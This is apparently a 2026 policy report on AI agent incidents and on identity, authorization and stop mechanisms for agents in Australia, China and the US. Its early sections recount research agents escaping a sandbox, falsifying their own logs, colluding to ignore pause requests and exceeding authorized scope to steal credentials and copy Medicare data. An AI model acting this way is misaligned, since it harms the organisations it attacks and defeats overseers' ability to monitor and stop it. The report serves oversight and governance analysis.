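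The records also have to come from a source that agents cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined were partly false because agents had made the log misrepresent what they had done. All the cases they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that the researchers received.

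In the Medicare case, the evidence was in OpenAI's records for 54 days before anyone looked. An audit trail shared with Services Australia would have helped to establish which files the agent copied, but it would not have led to earlier detection unless someone had searched it.

### Agents that knew the rules and broke them

These agents had been told what they were allowed to do. Agents in the July tests were clearly instructed to use only the intended flaw in their target program, and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". The Medicare agent had received a refusal. The agents could also have ignored a robots.txt file or a permission manifest.

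The agents responded no more reliably to stop requests. They developed their own words for coordinating, including HOLD, VETO and STOP. One agent asked the others to hold while it prepared to copy data, and they waited. Elsewhere, an agent complained that another group had "ignored our pause requests". A third agent recognised that it should not harm real systems and paused, but another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Agents receiving a stop message from Hugging Face would have had to weigh it against messages like these from their peers.

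An agent can be unsafe to rely on even when it has no malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but Hugging Face still had to replace its credentials.

An agent acting outside its instructions therefore can't be relied on to identify itself, read a site's rules or obey a request to stop. The operator, the network or the service has to enforce the controls. Hugging Face, for example, cancelled its stolen credentials without anyone else's cooperation and before it knew who had taken them.

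Even these controls can fail when agents are skilled at finding security flaws. OpenAI's isolated test environment was meant to be an enforcement point, but the agents got out through a service it depended on. By 13 July they could also create administrator credentials for themselves, so revoking any one credential would not have shut them out. OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that several independent controls should protect each security goal. An ordinary booking agent is much less capable of defeating such controls, but an airline that relies on one gateway should still consider what happens if an agent takes it over.

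Better instructions help to some extent. In OpenAI's early experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its public products. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, up to seven would have remained. The real number might have been zero, since agents drew one another into the attack, but one agent was enough to find the exposed credentials.

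### What changed by December 2026

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July. In its August report, it plans to narrow outgoing network access, run risky code in separate virtual machines, and add a second, independent layer of network controls. OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning and actions. It claims this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors with this incident in mind, so it is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

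A new OpenAI rule for staff may matter as much. Teams called in over an alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, the rule could have led to a pause by about 12:33 instead of 17:37. On 27 June, the alert was genuine and staff had traced it to the test, so they would have been expected to pause the test two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert.

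At the October hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even when it had only some of the facts. Its systems raise an alarm if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and this alarm allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI was also searching its records back to November 2025 for further cases, and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would set up an Australian task force to prevent future attacks.

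The Australian government began a review of its own IT and security systems. In November it accepted every recommendation of a rapid review into the Medicare incident (18, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). Companies will have to report misbehaving models and security incidents, and a new regulator will be able to test models and impose penalties. The government will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent such conduct. OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the June access. HeadTopics reports that the company broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

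Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the Australian government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The announcement set no reporting deadline and did not define when a model counts as out of control. Companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the 30 days that OpenAI waited after 11 August. It would not have affected the 54 days before that, and it would never begin for a company that never searches its records.

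## Government standards in China and the United States

Australia is writing its rules after an agent entered a government system. China and the United States had already begun publishing documents on how agents should identify themselves, what limits they should respect and how to withdraw their access. Most are guidance, but China has started to write some into binding rules for phones and other devices.

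### China's implementing opinions

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued implementing opinions on AI agents, which lawyers writing on Mondaq call a policy document. Many provisions only call on ministries and companies to "explore" or "study" something, according to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

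One of these is a registration platform that would manage agents' digital identities, help agents find one another and list what each can do. It would also hold information on an agent's developer and compliance certificates. An airline could use it to find out who made the seat agent, which A2A's Agent Card may leave out.

The opinions divide decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those that the agent may make alone. Ana's agent might compare fares by itself but need her authorization to pay. She would keep the right to know what it does and to make the final decision, and it must not exceed what she authorized. The opinions don't list which decisions belong in which group, so developers have to decide this for each product.

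The opinions call for built-in rules and "behavioral guardrails" to limit what agents do. They also call for tools that can detect, interrupt and block an agent that breaks the rules, and then recover from what it did. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts consider catastrophic scenarios overstated because people can still restrict an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. OpenAI's July incident is a reason to doubt this view, since its agents got around several restrictions of this kind.

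In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and can require companies to file their agents with the authorities, test them and recall them. The opinions also support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. For everyday entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A flight-booking agent could fall into either category.

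The lawyer Wang Xinrui, quoted in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, reads the opinions as aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms. He thinks narrow laws can deal with typical risks while products change quickly. Industry has begun on the voluntary part, with 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launching a self-regulation convention for agents in November, according to 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

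### A national standard in seven parts

China's standard on agent interconnection, GB/Z 185-2026, is much more detailed. The letters "GB/Z" mark it as guidance, and Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026) lists it among "guiding technical documents" that took effect on 22 May. More than 70 companies, universities and research institutes helped write it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) argues that China needed its own standard because there is no international consensus on MCP and A2A, and neither fully meets the industry's needs.

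| Part | Subject | Closest mechanism described earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall architecture | None |
| 2 | Identity codes | Names in the Agent Name Service |
| 3 | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | Certificates and OAuth |
| 4 | Descriptions of what an agent can do | A2A's Agent Card |
| 5 | Finding other agents | Agent directories |
| 6 | Interaction between agents | A2A's messages and tasks |
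| 7 | Calling outside tools | MCP |

Under this standard, the seat agent would go through the following steps:

1. Its operator applies to an identity registration service provider.
2. The provider verifies the agent, opens an account for it, allocates an identity code and issues credentials.
3. The operator registers a description of what the agent can do, so that Ana's agent can find it.
4. The two agents authenticate each other before they exchange anything else. Each then uses the result to decide what the other may do.
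5. If the seat agent goes wrong, its identity can be suspended and later reactivated, or revoked for good.

The fourth step is stricter than A2A, in which the seat agent may receive little information about its caller. The fifth step gives China's standard a stop mechanism, but suspension leaves the software running, as does revoking a certificate in the Agent Name Service. The ministry's explanation gives no deadline for a suspension to reach other services.

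Each code belongs to "one single agent", but the explanation doesn't settle whether forty copies of the seat agent need one code or forty.

The standard also leaves out much of the record that Ana would need in a dispute. In July, *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (周, 2026) quoted an official of the institute that led the drafting as saying that standards for auditing agents and for their transactions still had to be added. By then, the organisers of a conference in Beijing had issued more than 2,000 identity codes, according to *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026).

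### More than one registry

China also has at least two identity networks for agents. The first is AI Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), which the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) and Alibaba Cloud launched with other organisations in September. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes how it works. ATI ties an agent's identity to the domain name system (DNS), much as the Agent Name Service does. Certificates from two authorities back the identity, and a transparency log protects the registration records from later changes. One agent looks up another through DNS, then the two check each other's identity and open an encrypted connection.

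ATI's log records registrations, so it could help show who registered the seat agent, but not that the agent bought seat 14C. ATI doesn't handle Ana's permission either. 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026) stresses that ATI can confirm an agent's identity but does not approve each action.

The second network belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Trials began in Beijing and then in Xiamen on 18 September. 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) compares the network's services to an identity card and an address book for agents. CAICT later opened the network to outside users. Neither IT168 nor 厦门日报 mentions whether the two networks recognise each other's agents. If they don't, the seat agent's operator may have to register it twice, and anyone who wants the agent's identity withdrawn may have to contact both networks.

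### Framework 3.0 and the rules for phones

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, following earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. The new version has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, which OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compares to a personnel system. An organisation gives each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and clears up any processes still running.

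That last requirement goes further than suspending an identity code because it also covers the software, but it applies to an orderly retirement rather than an emergency.

The framework is guidance, but companies may find it hard to ignore. In an interview in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng said regulators can use it as a benchmark when supervising companies.

In November, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology went further with a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with a preinstalled agent. 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规* reports that such devices must pass checks on the agent when the ministry tests them for access to telecom networks. The agent should have a unique identity code "with reference to" the national standard. This makes the code part of a phone's approval process, even though the standard is only guidance. A company must submit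 a plan to the ministry before it sends an upgraded agent to phones already in use.

The notice also addresses whether an agent needs the consent of the service it uses, the issue behind Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta. App stores are to encourage developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may use their apps. An agent may not force access to an app without the developer's consent. On a Chinese phone, Ana's permission would therefore not be enough if the airline's app had refused agents.

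### NIST's work on agent identity

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST writes technical guidance and does not regulate companies. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence opened a project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and published a concept paper for it.

The paper proposes adapting existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The project would examine logs that trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the person or organisation that delegated the authority. In Ana's dispute, such a log would trace the $60 seat to the seat agent and, if every delegation was recorded, back to her. IETF engineers have also been trying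 to standardise such records.

A concept paper describes what a project might study, so it gives companies nothing to comply with. NIST asked for public comments on it by 2 April. A separate request for information on agent security closed on 9 March, according to Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative*. NIST also planned meetings from April on what was keeping companies in particular sectors from adopting agents, and intended to base pilot projects on the answers. It promised technical guidelines and reference architectures, which would show how the parts of a system fit together. The airline could test its own system against these, so they would be more useful to it than the concept paper.

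### Advice from six cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically on agents. The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents.

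On permissions, the agencies advise organisations to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed", as Zuplo quotes them. For the seat agent, this could mean a token that permits one seat purchase on one booking within the next ten minutes. They also want organisations to replace long-lived credentials and to treat each agent as having its own identity. If the seat agent used an employee's login, the operator's log would show the employee buying seat 14C.

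The guidance recommends isolating agents and revoking access so that one agent's failure doesn't spread. Zuplo reads this as a demand for a kill switch, but revoking access stops the agent only at services that check for revocation. The agencies also warn that logs can look legitimate during an attack.

Many companies could not follow this advice today. Zuplo cites a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks in which 63% of organisations could not hold agents to their intended purpose and 60% could not quickly shut down a misbehaving one. Kiteworks sells products that address these problems, so its figures may be too high.

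### What a company in both countries would have to build

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues an agent's identity | Registration service providers; CNNIC and CAICT support separate networks | Operators and private services; the government issues none |
| Central registration | Central allocation of codes under the standard, but several networks in practice | None |
| The user's authorization | Required in principle, with three kinds of decision | NIST is studying how to use existing standards |
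| Stopping an agent | Suspending or revoking its identity is part of a guiding standard; regulators can order recalls in sensitive sectors | Advice to isolate agents and revoke access |
| Records | Traceability is a goal; the audit standard is still to come | NIST is studying logs that lead back to a responsible person |
| Binding force | Mainly through the approval of devices | None from NIST's paper or the joint guidance |

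A third possibility is for a government to issue identities to agents itself. Estonia plans to do this, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. The article doesn't explain whether registration would be compulsory or what an Estonian identity would prove about an agent.

Suppose the seat agent's operator wants to offer it in both China and the United States, and a Chinese phone maker wants to preinstall it. The operator would need a list of all its agents that matches each agent's Chinese identity code to the certificates and OAuth client IDs it uses elsewhere. It would also need software to translate between the Chinese formats and those of A2A and MCP.

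The operator could use the same permissions and logs in both countries. A second article on Mondaq advises companies in China to record who authorized an agent, what it may do and why, when the permission expires, and how to withdraw it. An American company that followed the joint guidance would need much the same record.

If the operator suspends only the Chinese code, a service abroad that checks only the agent's OAuth token will keep accepting that token until it expires. The operator should therefore have a single stop procedure that suspends the code, revokes the tokens and halts every copy of the software, and should test it regularly.

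### The case for mandatory rules

The main argument for mandatory rules is that companies that save money by skipping a control often don't bear the harm. If the seat agent has no working stop mechanism, the airline loses sales while the operator loses little. A voluntary standard attracts operators who were already careful, while a legal duty also applies to the others, if someone can identify them and enforce it.

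Identity systems also become more useful as more people join. An airline has little reason to check for identity codes if only one agent in a hundred has one, and an operator has little reason to register if no airline checks. A law can require operators to register and airlines to check from the same day. It can also require companies to report incidents, as Australia plans to do.

Guidance can have some of this effect without a law. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) predicts that compliance expectations will rise and advises companies to keep records of how they reduced risks. But companies then face requirements that no legislature has debated, and a small operator may not know which recommendations a regulator or customer will treat as compulsory.

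### The case for voluntary standards

Protocols for agents are still changing quickly. If a law in early 2026 had required services to identify agents by MCP session ID, it would have relied on a feature that the maintainers removed in July. TC260 has replaced its framework every year, which is easier to do with guidance than with legislation. A weak design can last a long time even when no law requires it, as the internet's routing protocol has.

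A central registry also creates a surveillance risk, because its operator could see which services looked up Ana's agent. Services could reduce this risk by checking their own signed copy of the agent's status, but they would then learn of a suspension later. The operator could also shut an agent out of every service that relied on the registry. The Linux Foundation (2026) presents its Agent Name Service as a way to avoid such central control, though an agent's name would still depend on whoever controls its domain.

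Mandatory checks can also help large platforms exclude competitors. 虎嗅网 warns that a platform might cite security to justify admitting only its own agent. A law could require platforms to publish their conditions and let rejected operators appeal, but the regulator would have to judge whether each security objection was genuine.

Different mandatory standards could divide the web, which Geopolitechs compares to the splintering of the internet. It argues for at least a basic consensus on safety protocols, logging, permissions and risk controls. There are some attempts to avoid a split. China published an initiative in July for global cooperation on trust and interoperability between agents, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation association that works on agent standards. But China also plans to promote its own standard abroad,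 with versions in English, Russian and Arabic.

One compromise is to mandate the result and leave the method open. A law could require the operator of a high-risk agent to halt every copy within ten minutes and to pass a yearly test, without naming a protocol. Engineers could then replace a weak design without waiting for a new law. Someone whose agent books two flights a year could be exempt. The rule would be hardest to enforce against an operator abroad, because the government enforcing it could not watch the test or inspect the machines.
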